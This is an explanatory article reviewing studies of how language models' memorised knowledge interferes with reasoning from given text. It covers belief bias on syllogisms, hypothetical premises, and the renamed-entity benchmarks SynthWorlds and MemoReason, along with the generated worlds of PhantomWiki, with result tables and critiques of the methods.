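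Most models did better on suppositions that contradicted a real fact than on imaginary ones. After reading 2,880 responses, Basmov and colleagues concluded that a conflict with memory makes most models more inclined to reply "None", which is the correct answer for these sentences. Llama 2 instead gave the real-world answer more often when there was a conflict, and it showed no such improvement. A researcher who tested only false facts, without the imaginary suppositions, would have wrongly credited the other models with understanding conditionals.

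The models that seemed to follow the text when it made plain statements did not do so when it described a hypothetical world. A model could read that the Deutsche Mark "may be" Germany's currency now and still answer "Euro", which the text never mentions, when asked for the country's currency. Explicit instructions to ignore outside knowledge raised scores for most models, and asking afterwards whether the text really supported the answer usually raised them further. Neither method removed the difference in scores between plain and hypothetical sentences.

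To reason from a supposition, a model must keep the supposed world separate from the real one, but it must also combine the supposition with facts it remembers. If the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, which country would it be in? The answer requires both the false premise and the remembered fact that Rome is in Italy, so a model that suppressed its memory entirely would fail. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* tested models on problems that combine a changed fact with stored knowledge, and found that they often relied on stored knowledge alone.

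### What has changed with newer models

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, have largely overcome the content effect on short syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. The set contained 40 arguments in ordinary words, a nonsense version of each, and a copy of all 80 with the premises in reverse order. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 100% of items where logic and belief agreed and 98.6% of items where they conflicted. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 99.2% and 98.4%. Replacing the ordinary words with nonsense changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer in only about 1% of cases.

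Other models had much larger gaps, including 28.0 points for Qwen3-Next Thinking, which is also a reasoning model, and 31.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. The make-up of the test set explains a good part of these gaps, which Poddar and colleagues attribute to belief. Because they count nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, 64 of the 82 items on which logic and belief "agree" are invalid arguments, compared with 20 of the 78 on which they "conflict". A model that called every argument invalid would have a gap of 52 points, even though the believability of the conclusions had no effect on its answers.

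Qwen3-Next Thinking did lean heavily that way, rejecting more than half of the valid arguments. A model with the same overall error rates, but whose answers did not depend on content, would have a gap of about 30 points, so Qwen3-Next Thinking's 28.0-point gap is not evidence of belief bias. Some other models do show the bias. For Kimi-K2-Instruct, overall error rates explain only 1.5 points of the 7.5-point gap.

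Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested 11 models on six datasets and told them to ignore whether the premises were true. Average accuracy on valid problems was 72% when the conclusion agreed with what the models knew and 58% when it conflicted. The table gives results for five models on syllogisms and on FOLIO, a collection of longer logic problems. The last two rows show reasoning models.

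| Model | Syllogisms, agrees | Syllogisms, conflicts | FOLIO, agrees | FOLIO, conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96.5% | 49.3% | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.8% | 65.9% | 91.4% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 76.1% | 88.1% | 68.1% |
| o3-mini | 89.7% | 89.7% | 90.9% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 98.6% | 97.6% | 94.6% | 79.3% |

On syllogisms the gap has nearly vanished for the two reasoning models, but on FOLIO it is still about 15 points. The FOLIO figure is weaker evidence, though. FOLIO has no labels for believability, so Joishy and colleagues had the models judge whether each conclusion was true. The two columns therefore contain different problems, and one group may be harder. The team also built CounterLogic, a dataset with equal numbers of believable and unbelievable items for each rule of logic. On CounterLogic the gap was 2 points for o3-mini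 and 4 for the DeepSeek model, and it averaged about 4 across all 11 models.

The gap was small on average but varied widely between rules. It was minimal for "if A then B; A; therefore B", the only rule in PrOntoQA, and over 30 points for "A or B; not A; therefore B". Saparov and He's choice of rule may partly explain why they found only slight harm from false premises.

Joishy and colleagues also repeated the three-way comparison, replacing words like "cat" with random strings like "nsjf". Every model they compared was less accurate on these gibberish syllogisms than on believable ones, but more accurate than on unbelievable ones. Memory therefore improved accuracy on believable content and hurt it on unbelievable content, whereas in the 2022 experiment on InstructGPT it had mostly helped.

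The harm was fairly easy to reduce. Joishy and colleagues first asked the model whether the conclusion was factually correct, and then, in a second message, whether it followed from the premises. This cut the average gap from 14 points to 7. GPT-4o's accuracy on syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions rose from 76.1% to 99.8%, so the model must have been capable of the logic already. Putting both questions in a single message brought no improvement, and the two-message method lowered Llama 3.1 8B's overall accuracy on syllogisms from 95.5% to 84.1%.

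Researchers still treat the content effect as an open problem. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a competition with 960 syllogisms, balanced for validity and believability, which scored each system as:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A system with no content effect keeps its full accuracy, while a content effect of 1 divides the score by about 1.7.

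The newest models in the studies by Poddar and Joishy date from 2025. The evidence on hypothetical sentences comes from Basmov and colleagues, who tested only models released in 2023. Chain-of-thought instructions helped some of those models with hypothetical sentences and hurt others, so the results give little basis for predicting how a current reasoning model would do.

### Is it a mistake to favour believable conclusions?

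The habit is defensible outside a logic test, where premises are often wrong and an absurd conclusion is a good reason to suspect them. Someone who hears a valid argument that whales walk should probably reject one of its premises rather than accept the conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues discuss a related defence, that content effects help people reason quickly and effectively in the situations they usually meet, where time and memory are limited. A language model might acquire the same habit because most of the text it learns to predict is believable, or because it copies human mistakes. Their experiments can't distinguish between these two explanations.

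The defence from doubtful premises can justify rejecting a valid argument whose conclusion is absurd, but not accepting an invalid argument whose conclusion happens to be true, because doubting the premises can't make the conclusion follow from them. Yet this second error is the larger one in people and in most of the models that Lampinen and colleagues tested. In a 1983 experiment they cite, people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

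The argument from limited time is stronger here, since checking a conclusion that already seems true may not be worth the effort. It also fits the finding that the effect nearly disappears on syllogisms in several models that reason at length. But explaining why a reasoner takes the shortcut doesn't make the answer correct, and neither does the observation that people take it too. In these experiments the question was whether the conclusion follows, and Joishy and colleagues said explicitly that the truth of the premises didn't matter. A user who writes "assume that" is likewise asking what follows from the premises, whether or not they are true.

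If a model accepts conclusions partly because they are true, its score on problems about the real world overstates how well it reasons from the text, whether or not this habit is sensible.

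## SynthWorlds: one encyclopaedia with real and with invented names

The short logic problems about cats and wumpuses give the model every premise it needs. When people ask an assistant a question, it usually has to find the relevant pages first, and memory can help with the search as well as the reasoning. To measure that help, Gu and colleagues, from the University of Washington, Stanford, EPFL and Google Research, built two copies of a small encyclopaedia with the same sentences and the same links between pages, but with real names in one and invented names in the other. They released SynthWorlds in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

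Results from an invented encyclopaedia alone would be hard to interpret, although it would have taken less work to make. If a model fails in an invented world, the reasoning may be too difficult for it, or it may lack background knowledge that it normally relies on. If it succeeds, the result doesn't show how much it would have relied on memory in a familiar setting.

Gu and colleagues wanted only facts about named entities, such as the years of Barack Obama's presidency, to become useless. General knowledge, such as the fact that hospitals have doctors or that a parent's parent is a grandparent, should be equally useful in both copies.

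### Choosing the facts and inventing the names

The facts come from Wikidata, which stores each one as a subject, a relation and an object (for example, "Ryan Reynolds, place of birth, Vancouver"). Gu and colleagues began with the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages and added connected entities in 11 rounds.

A few relations, such as "located in", dominate Wikidata, so a proportional sample would have been repetitive. The team therefore gave rarer relations a better chance. When the program added facts about an entity, it picked relation *r* with the probability

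*P*(*r*) = *n*(*r*)^0.4 / Σ *n*(*k*)^0.4

where *n*(*r*) is the number of available facts with that relation, and the sum runs over all of the entity's relations. If an entity has 100 facts of one kind and a single fact of another, the rare relation's chance rises from 1% to about 14%. From the resulting network the team kept only the densest part, in which every entity has at least 19 connections to others.

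Next, GPT-4o-mini invented the new names. It received the type of thing to be named, such as a city or a research university, but not the old name. This makes a new name less likely to echo the original. "Torioka", for example, would still suggest Japan if it replaced Tokyo. Some Wikidata types contain names, so the program replaced those too, changing "city in British Columbia" to "city in province of country".

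Many names also contain other names. The program treats two entities as related by name if one name includes the other and Wikidata records a fact that connects them. It renames the entity with the shorter name first, then uses the new name within the longer one. For example, Vancouver became Metronis, and George Vancouver, the city's namesake, became Altheon Metronis. Readers of the renamed copy can therefore still guess that the two are connected, as readers of the original can.

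All dates move forward by 39 years, so a parent is still born before a child and a ten-year career still lasts ten years. Gu and colleagues left out populations, heights and other measurements because they could not be handled so simply. If an invented mountain is 8,848 metres tall, it is obviously Everest. But changing such figures makes general knowledge unreliable. For example, a page might describe a city of forty people with an underground railway, which a reader would rightly doubt.

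Words that Wikidata writes without a capital letter, such as "dog" and "oxygen", keep their usual form. Some of these words can reveal the original name behind an invented one. If a page says that the chemical element einsteinium is named after a renamed physicist, for example, the physicist is identifiable as Einstein. The team deleted the renamed pages where this could happen and describes a more general solution as future work.

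### Writing the invented pages first

Gu and colleagues created the pages with invented names first and made the real-name versions from them. GPT-5-mini wrote each page from a list of renamed facts, attached a Wikidata number to the entities it had mentioned, and then used those numbers to put the real names and dates back. A model writing about Austria may add something about Vienna from memory, but if Austria has an invented name, the model has only the list to work from.

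For each page, the team used either the facts in which the entity was the subject or those in which it was the object, whichever set was larger. When they had given the model both, it sometimes described one person as both the son and the father of another.

The science fiction writer Robert Silverberg has a page in each copy:

| | Real-named page | Renamed page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Robert Silverberg | Yardley Raleth Quor |
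| Born | 15 January 1935, Brooklyn | 15 January 1974, Myrthwood |
| Native language | English | Velthar |
| Religion | Judaism | Veltharion |
| Influences | Jack Vance, Roger Zelazny | Caelian Casado, Fythar Rees |
| Start of career | 1955 | 1994 |
| A nomination | Hugo Award for Best Short Story, 1970 | The Wordsmith's Triumph, 2009 |
| Genre | science fiction | science fiction |

The renamed copy matches the original closely but not perfectly. "The Wordsmith's Triumph" sounds like a literary prize, as the rules require, but readers can no longer tell from the name that the prize is for short stories. This may make the renamed copy slightly harder even for a model that remembers nothing about Silverberg.

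Software then compared the two versions of every page. Both had to contain the same links, no invented name could remain in the real version, and the texts had to score above 0.85 on a similarity measure that counts edits.

For the last filter, the team showed GPT-5-mini each renamed page, told it that the page described something real under a false name, and asked it to reason its way to the original. They deleted every page whose subject it identified. This filter is stricter than the actual tests, where nobody tells the model about the renaming. It cost $188 of the $372 the whole project spent on model use, more than writing the pages did.

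Even so, the filter misses any page that the guesser fails to recognise. Mumbai's page survived under the name Crescendo. In the renamed text, the city still passes out of one state's control on 14 August, after 89 years, and someone who knows the history of British India might well recognise that. The filter also checks one page at a time, whereas a model that follows links could combine clues from several. It probably also tends to delete the people and places with the most recognisable histories, which are the ones where a model's memory would have helped most.

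Two researchers checked 798 facts on 28 pages and found that the pages contradicted none of them. The pages expressed 98.8% of the facts they were supposed to contain. Another researcher read 30 pairs of questions and was satisfied with all of them. A few errors probably remain, though. One of the sample questions that Gu and colleagues print for the real-named copy is about when somebody began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that was never converted back.

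Each finished copy has 6,290 pages, according to the paper's table of statistics. The figure in the introduction is 6,920, presumably a transposition of digits. The pages draw on 161,000 facts and contain about 1.5 million tokens. As on Wikipedia, most pages have few links and a few hubs have many.

### Two tasks, and the gap with and without help

The first task consists of 1,200 multi-hop questions, each in a real and a renamed version. One example is "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" In the renamed version, Reynolds is Derek Veylan and the answer is Altheon Metronis. The team built each question from a chain or branching pattern of two to four facts, all from different pages. GPT-5-mini wrote a simple question for each fact and merged them into one, leaving out the intermediate names. A harder question is which organisation employs Johann Bernoulli's doctoral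 student and also has Alexander Todd's doctoral advisor as a member. A reader has to identify both men before looking for the organisation, which is the Russian Academy of Sciences.

The second task resembles the game of getting from one Wikipedia page to another by clicking links. The agent, a language model that can click a link or go back, has 30 steps to connect each of 1,000 pairs of pages. The shortest route has a median length of 5 clicks and a maximum of 11. The team graded difficulty by the average number of clicks someone choosing links at random would need, from 50 in the easiest group to as many as 10 million in the hardest.

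For both tasks, Gu and colleagues calculate the knowledge advantage gap twice, once when the model has only its memory (the baseline gap) and once when it can also use the pages (the assisted gap). The baseline gap minus the assisted gap shows how much the pages narrow the gap. A negative result means they widen it.

"Memory alone" means the closed-book condition for questions, but in navigation it means that the agent sees the links on each page without the text. The agent can still make some progress with invented names, because the names show what kind of thing each link leads to, and well-connected pages are useful intermediate stops in any world.

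### Where the question-answering gap comes from

The team scored answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer and *R* is the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced. Scores here are multiplied by 100.

GPT-5-mini answered the questions under four conditions. With one retrieval step, the system searches once, using the question. With interleaved retrieval, the model alternates between reasoning and searching for up to ten steps. In the last condition, the researchers supplied the right pages, plus enough irrelevant ones to make ten. Recall is the share of the needed pages that appeared in the top five search results.

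| GPT-5-mini | Real names | Invented names | Gap | Recall, real | Recall, invented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-book | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | none | none |
| One retrieval step | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 56.1% | 45.0% |
| Interleaved retrieval and reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 58.9% | 52.2% |
| Right pages supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 100% | 100% |

When given the right pages, GPT-5-mini did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. So unfamiliar names did not stop it from reading the pages or combining their information. It did worse with invented names only when it had to rely on a search, and the search had lower recall in the renamed copy (45.0%, against 56.1% with real names).

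A difference of 11 points in recall can matter a lot because a question needs several pages. If a question needs three pages and the search finds each one independently, it would find all three about 18% of the time with a recall of 56.1%, but only about 9% of the time with 45.0%. Real searches don't find pages independently like this, but the example shows how a modest loss per page can halve how often the search finds every page a question needs.

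The cause is probably that a single search has to find pages the question doesn't name. For example, one SynthWorlds question is when the screenwriter of "The City on the Edge of Forever", a *Star Trek* episode, was nominated for a certain award. The answer is on the page about Harlan Ellison, whom the question doesn't name. The search system, HippoRAG 2, uses a language model to index the pages and another trained model to compare texts. Models trained on text about Ellison may connect him with the episode, but they have no such association between an invented screenwriter and an invented title. If this is right, the gap comes partly from what the search system's models learned in training, rather than from the memory of the model that writes the answer. Gu and colleagues also suspect that search systems built on language models may handle unfamiliar material poorly.

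Interleaved retrieval avoids the problem because the model can search for the screenwriter's name after reading it on the first page. Recall rose by 7.2 points in the renamed copy but only 2.8 in the real one, and the score rose by 13.7 points in the renamed copy and 4.5 in the real one.

Memory can also supply a fact that the search missed, so poor recall does not explain the whole gap. The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash allow a rough check. With interleaved retrieval, its recall was almost the same in the two copies, at 60.6% and 57.5%, but it scored 46.8 with real names and 38.3 with invented ones. Much of that 8.5-point difference must have a cause other than recall, and the obvious candidate is that the model supplied missing facts from memory. This too can happen only when the search has missed pages.

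It may also explain why a single retrieval step widened GPT-5-mini's gap from 21.4 to 25.4. Some questions can be answered only by combining a retrieved fact with a remembered one, and in the renamed copy the model has no remembered fact to use. Retrieval could therefore widen the gap even if the model relied on memory no more than before. Gu and colleagues instead take the wider gap as a sign that this kind of retrieval reinforces a model's reliance on memory.

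The baseline gap also depends on how hard the questions are. Closed-book scores with real names fell as the questions got harder, while scores with invented names stayed at zero, so a set with more easy questions would have produced a larger gap.

### The other models

Three other models took the same question-answering tests.

| Gap in F1 points | Closed-book | One retrieval step | Interleaved | Right pages supplied |
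| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.4 | 25.4 | 16.2 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.8 | 20.1 | 8.5 | −4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15.5 | 20.8 | 12.3 | −10.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.8 | 21.5 | 14.7 | −9.2 |

The pattern is the same throughout, but the results for the two GPT-OSS models show that a smaller gap can be misleading. Both models had trouble with the format required for interleaved retrieval. GPT-OSS-20B's gap fell from 20.8 to 12.3 because its score with real names dropped from 41.0 to 30.7. Its score with invented names also fell, from 20.2 to 18.4, so the smaller gap does not mean the model handled unfamiliar material better.

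When given the right pages, all four models scored higher with the invented names than with the real ones. For GPT-5-mini, the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so the difference may be noise. For GPT-OSS-20B, the difference of 10.3 points is too large to be noise. Gu and colleagues think that real names make models recall facts that interfere with reading. For example, their page on Mumbai lists the Kingdom of England and the British Raj as states the city has belonged to, but leaves out India. A model asked for the city's country could easily answer India from memory, which is true but wrong according to the page. When the city is renamed Crescendo, the model has no remembered country to give.

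The scoring may contribute too. One correct answer in the real-named copy is "William I, German Emperor". The reply "William I" identifies the right man but scores only 67 because it leaves out half the words. Invented people may have plainer names, which models would shorten less often.

Tighidet and colleagues found the opposite with a different set of documents. All nine of their models did worse on the renamed version even though they were given the document, so the advantage of invented names in SynthWorlds does not hold in general.

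### Navigating by links

Six models played the navigation game. The table shows how often they reached the target page.

| Model | Links only: real | Links only: invented | Gap | With page text: real | With page text: invented | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.8% | 19.8% | 31.0 | 52.3% | 30.6% | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.1% | 15.6% | 20.5 | 41.5% | 28.0% | 13.5 |
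| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.6% | 13.2% | 15.4 | 31.5% | 22.4% | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.9% | 16.2% | 23.7 | 45.6% | 30.3% | 15.3 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 45.3% | 17.4% | 27.9 | 49.4% | 31.6% | 17.8 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 43.6% | 16.2% | 27.4 | 45.4% | 28.5% | 16.9 |

Page text helped every model more in the renamed copy. It raised GPT-5-mini's score by 10.8 points there and by 1.5 with real names. Agents given page text could also read the target page from the start. An agent may already know a good deal about George Vancouver, but without the target page it has little idea what kind of person Altheon Metronis is or where to look for him.

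Yet the text never closed the gap in navigation, although the right pages had closed it for questions. This is probably because the agent has to guess which link leads towards the target without having opened the linked pages, and knowing the real world makes that guess much better. Longer reasoning did not remove the advantage either. Kimi-K2-Thinking, the reasoning version of Kimi-K2, had nearly the same gaps as the ordinary version.

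Gu and colleagues looked for direct signs of memory in what the agents wrote before each click. One agent, on its way to the page about the Brussels metropolitan area, noted that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. The team counted the steps in which an agent mentioned at least one entity that had not appeared on the pages it had visited. With real names and links only, GPT-5-mini did so in 48% of steps and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 60%. With page text, the figures fell to 35% and 15%. In the renamed copy the count was zero, which also suggests that the agents did not write down guesses about what the invented names stood for.

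These counts show that the agents brought in remembered facts, but they are a poor measure of how much those facts mattered. Gemini's rate fell by three quarters once it could read the pages, while its gap fell by only a third. Part of the fall in the rate is probably automatic, because an agent that reads whole pages sees many more names, and a name it has already seen doesn't count as outside knowledge. An agent can also use a remembered fact without writing it down.

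### The limits of one pair of worlds

Gu and colleagues tested one pair of encyclopaedias and two tasks, and they warn that results could differ with other kinds of facts or a different pattern of links. The method also must start from a large set of consistent facts, and someone has to decide which names would let a model draw on its memory. For computer code, they suggest renaming whole libraries and their functions.

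Researchers can create a fresh pair of worlds by choosing different starting subjects or generating new names, which will be useful if the published pages end up in training data. The team estimates that a less exhaustive version of the guessing filter would reduce the cost of a new pair to around $200.

### PhantomWiki, a world without a real twin

Besides renaming, another way to get an encyclopaedia that no model has memorised is to generate one from scratch, as Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) do in *PhantomWiki*. They decided against editing real facts because a change in one article can contradict another. For example, if Mozart's birth year were changed to 2025, Beethoven's article could no longer say that the two may have met in 1787.

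Their program draws random family trees, adds friendships between random pairs of people, and gives everyone a job, a hobby and a birth date that fits the family tree. Fixed templates turn these facts into short articles with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." The team tried having Llama-3.3-70B write the articles, but it introduced errors. A grammar then generates questions like "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?", and Prolog, a programming language for logic, works out every correct answer. Difficulty is easy to adjust, for example by asking about more distant relatives. A nephew is two steps away, as a sibling's son, and a second cousin is five. Generating a world of 100,000 people takes about six minutes on an ordinary processor.

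The table gives the F1 scores of Llama-3.3-70B, which saw worked examples of step-by-step reasoning in every condition.

| People in the world | All articles in the prompt | Four articles, retrieved once | Searching while reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 48.4 | 20.0 | 35.8 |
| 500 | 26.0 | 11.5 | 35.6 |
| 5,000 | too long to fit | 8.7 | 30.9 |

A single search does badly here for the same reason as in SynthWorlds. The question about the nephew names only David, so the system has to read David's article before it can look up his friend. All the models that Gong and colleagues tested scored near zero with a single search on questions that needed five or more steps.

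PhantomWiki can't show whether memory would have helped, because its worlds have no real-named version to compare. Its articles are also far plainer than real prose, which is one of Gu and colleagues' objections to synthetic tests of this kind. But PhantomWiki needs no guessing filter, because its David isn't a real person whom a model could recognise, and a researcher can generate a new world for every test.

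Gong and colleagues left it to future work to check whether their worlds resist memorisation. A later experiment provides some evidence that they do, and also connects the two projects. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to search PhantomWiki worlds by rewarding them for correct final answers. The trained models did as well in a new world of the same size as in the one they had trained on, so they had not simply memorised its inhabitants.

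The team then tested the models on 500 pairs of SynthWorlds questions, with retrieval:

| Model | Before: real | Before: invented | Gap | After: real | After: invented | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 | 9.9 | 7.8 | 34.6 | 34.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 39.1 | 40.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 30.8 | 27.0 | 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.3 | 10.3 | 7.0 | 26.7 | 18.3 | 8.4 |

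Scores with real names also rose, although the models had trained only on fictional people. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar benefit for models that are given the documents and don't have to search for them.

Kabra and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same number of questions about the real world, and its gap grew from 8 to 11 points. They argue that real questions let a model answer from remembered facts during training, while fictional ones force it to search. That explanation fits the two Qwen models, whose gaps nearly disappeared after training on fictional questions. It fits less well with Llama-3.2-3B, which kept most of its gap, and Phi-4-mini, whose gap grew slightly even though the model improved in both worlds.

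## MemoReason: the same document with its names and numbers replaced

Much of the gap in SynthWorlds came from searching, where knowing the real world helps. MemoReason, published in September 2026 by Tighidet and colleagues from BNP Paribas, Sorbonne University and Criteo, removes the search. It gives a model one short document, one question and an instruction to use only the document. The model answers the question once for the original document and once for each of ten versions with different names, dates and quantities.

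### From an article to a template

The 100 documents cover famous subjects that probably appear in most models' training data. Most are introductions to Wikipedia articles on topics such as space missions, earthquakes, companies and sports tournaments. The documents about public attacks are news articles.

The idea comes from GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark that turned short word problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. An encyclopaedia article is harder to turn into a template because its facts depend on one another. The MemoReason team therefore marked every replaceable name, date and number with one of 14 types, such as person, place, award or law, and an attribute, such as "full name" or "nationality". Pronouns count as attributes of a person, so if an invented woman replaces a man, "he" becomes "she" throughout.

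Each document also has about 31 rules that the replacements must obey. If a report counts fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new total must equal the sum of the new parts. If someone was among ten selected players, the new number must be at least two. Events in consecutive years stay a year apart, and all dates keep their original order. New numbers come from a limited range around the old ones, to avoid implausible values such as a lifespan of 800 years.

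A remembered duration stayed correct in SynthWorlds, but in MemoReason the intervals between dates can change too, which makes it wrong.

An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, rules, questions and answers. Fifteen colleagues then checked the drafts independently and met to settle their disagreements. They corrected almost half of the question-answer pairs. The whole job took about 200 hours, or two hours per document. A later audit found subtle problems in 15 more questions, about 1.4% of the set at that stage, and the team corrected those too.

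### Inventing the replacements

The agent also proposed the invented names, which had to be pronounceable and suit what they named. For instance, a left-wing party could not have a name that sounded right-wing. The team rejected any name that turned up on Wikipedia or in a web search. They generated the dates and quantities with a solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying a set of equations and limits.

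Some descriptions, such as "the greatest sprinter", identify their subject even when the name is changed. The annotators made these phrases vaguer unless the document needed them, but the original is sometimes still recognizable. One published sample describes an invented country, Velanthor, which was liberated in 1938 and then became a short-lived commonwealth that dissolved during a war. In 1949 one man formed its present semi-presidential system. The original is almost certainly France, where the Fourth Republic followed the liberation of 1944 and Charles de Gaulle founded the Fifth in 1958.

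The question is how many years passed between the two events. The text gives 11, and a model that recognised France and relied on memory would answer 14. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 9, which matches neither.

### Answers that change, stay the same or are missing

Every document has twelve questions, one for each combination of four question types and three answer classes. Extractive questions ask for a fact stated in the document. Arithmetic questions require a calculation with the document's numbers, and temporal questions require reasoning about dates, ages or durations. Inference questions cover any other kind of reasoning.

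The answer classes describe how renaming affects the correct answer. To show how they differ, this example uses made-up questions and a shortened version of one of the 100 documents, on the Apollo program. The original might read: "NASA ran the Apollo program from 1961 to 1972. Its first crewed flight was in 1968, and Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon in 1969." A renamed version might read: "The Orvane Bureau ran the Velmic program from 1957 to 1970. Its first crewed flight was in 1965, and Tarlen Moskave and Bredin Quolt landed on the Moon in 1967."

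| Answer class | Question | Original | Renamed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variant | How many years after the program began was its first crewed flight? | 7 | 8 |
| Invariant | Did the first crewed flight come before the landing? | yes | yes |
| Refusal | Where was Neil Armstrong (or Tarlen Moskave) born? | cannot be determined | cannot be determined |

A model that knows Armstrong came from Ohio must keep that to itself, because the document doesn't mention it.

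The 1,200 original questions have 12,000 renamed counterparts. Software first checks whether an answer exactly matches the correct one. If it doesn't, a language model judges whether the two mean the same thing. Its judgments matched a human's on all 200 answers the team checked.

### Two explanations for a lower score

Tighidet and colleagues separate two reasons a model might do worse on the renamed documents. The first is a general memorization bias, in which familiar material somehow makes the reasoning easier. This bias would lower scores on renamed documents without making any particular wrong answer more likely.

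The other hypothesis, the Strong Parametric Shortcut Hypothesis, is that models skip the reasoning and recall a stored answer. A model asked about the Velmic program would then say 7 instead of 8. Its accuracy would drop little on invariant questions, where the stored answer is still correct.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) makes a similar prediction about mathematics problems that models sometimes solve without writing out their reasoning. If a small edit changes the meaning of a problem, a model that memorised the solution should tend to repeat the old answer, while a model that reasons should give a new one. Rewording a problem without changing its meaning should hinder recall but not reasoning.

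The shortcut rate tests the second hypothesis directly, because it counts the wrong answers that match the original document's answer. It could not be calculated for earlier invented documents that had no matching real questions.

### How the nine models did

The table lists the models from most to least accurate on the renamed documents. The first three columns of figures show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original documents to the renamed ones. The shortcut rates are for reasoning questions with variant answers.

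| Model | Variant, reasoning | Variant, extractive | Invariant, reasoning | Shortcut rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8 | −3.1 | −1.7 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −8.0 | −7.8 | +0.4 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −6.6 | −5.0 | −1.6 | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −7.0 | −7.0 | −3.3 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −6.5 | −5.4 | −4.2 | 2.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | −6.5 | −4.2 | −0.5 | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −6.6 | −1.9 | +1.5 | 3.2% |
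| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −8.1 | −9.3 | −3.2 | 1.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | −7.8 | −6.0 | −6.0 | 2.5% |

On reasoning questions with variant answers, every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points, and all nine drops were statistically significant. The losses are surprisingly similar for models of such different ability.

Scores fell most on inference questions, by an average of 10.8 points, compared with 6.0 on temporal questions and 4.9 on arithmetic. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that models are trained on a lot of arithmetic and that temporal questions follow a few regular patterns, while inference questions are too varied for pattern matching. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct had the largest drop, 15.7 points on inference questions, but that figure is based on 100 original questions and has a confidence interval from 6.5 to 24.8 points, so it's a poor guide to the size of the effect in general.

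The paper gives too little attention to the extractive questions. They need almost no reasoning, yet scores on them fell by an average of 5.5 points, about three quarters of the drop on reasoning questions. Much of the loss may therefore come from difficulty finding the right fact in an unfamiliar document rather than from reasoning about it. Gu and colleagues found no such loss in SynthWorlds when they supplied the right pages.

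On invariant reasoning questions, the average drop was only 2.1 points. The drop was significant for three models, and two others did slightly better on the renamed documents.

The refusal questions show no clear pattern. Tighidet and colleagues see a hint that models are more willing to guess about real subjects because they remember something they could say. That sounds plausible, but the data give it little support, since five of the nine models did slightly worse on the renamed refusal questions that required reasoning than on the originals.

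Renaming also turned some wrong answers into right ones. On questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly about the original document, 5.5% of its answers about the renamed versions were wrong. Of its correct answers about the renamed versions, 2.1% were to questions it had got wrong about the original. The first rate was higher than the second for all nine models, and significantly higher for seven.

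### Small gaps and large error ratios

Averaged over all twelve kinds of question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.67% on the original documents and 92.30% on the renamed ones. A gap of 3.37 points looks minor for such an accurate model. But the share of wrong answers rose from 4.33% to 7.70%, and Tighidet and colleagues report this as an error ratio:

error ratio = (100 − 92.30) / (100 − 95.67) = 7.70 / 4.33 ≈ 1.78

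The model made 1.78 times as many mistakes when the document was unfamiliar. For 1,200 questions, that means about 92 mistakes instead of 52.

The ratio depends heavily on how many mistakes a model makes to begin with. GPT-OSS-120B had almost the same gap as Claude, 3.38 points against 3.37, but its ratio was only 1.53 because it started with more errors. OLMo-3-7B-Think had the largest gap, 5.31 points, and a ratio of 1.28. A higher ratio therefore doesn't mean that a model depends more on memory than others. Because strong models start with so few mistakes, their ratios are also sensitive to faults in the test. If replacing the numbers made even 1% of the renamed questions ambiguous, that alone could explain a noticeable part of Claude's gap.

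### Replacing only some of the entities

MemoReason also includes versions that replace only 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the entities, chosen at random, while still following the rules. With half the entities replaced, a document about Apollo might say that Neil Armstrong landed on the Moon in 1967 for the Orvane Bureau.

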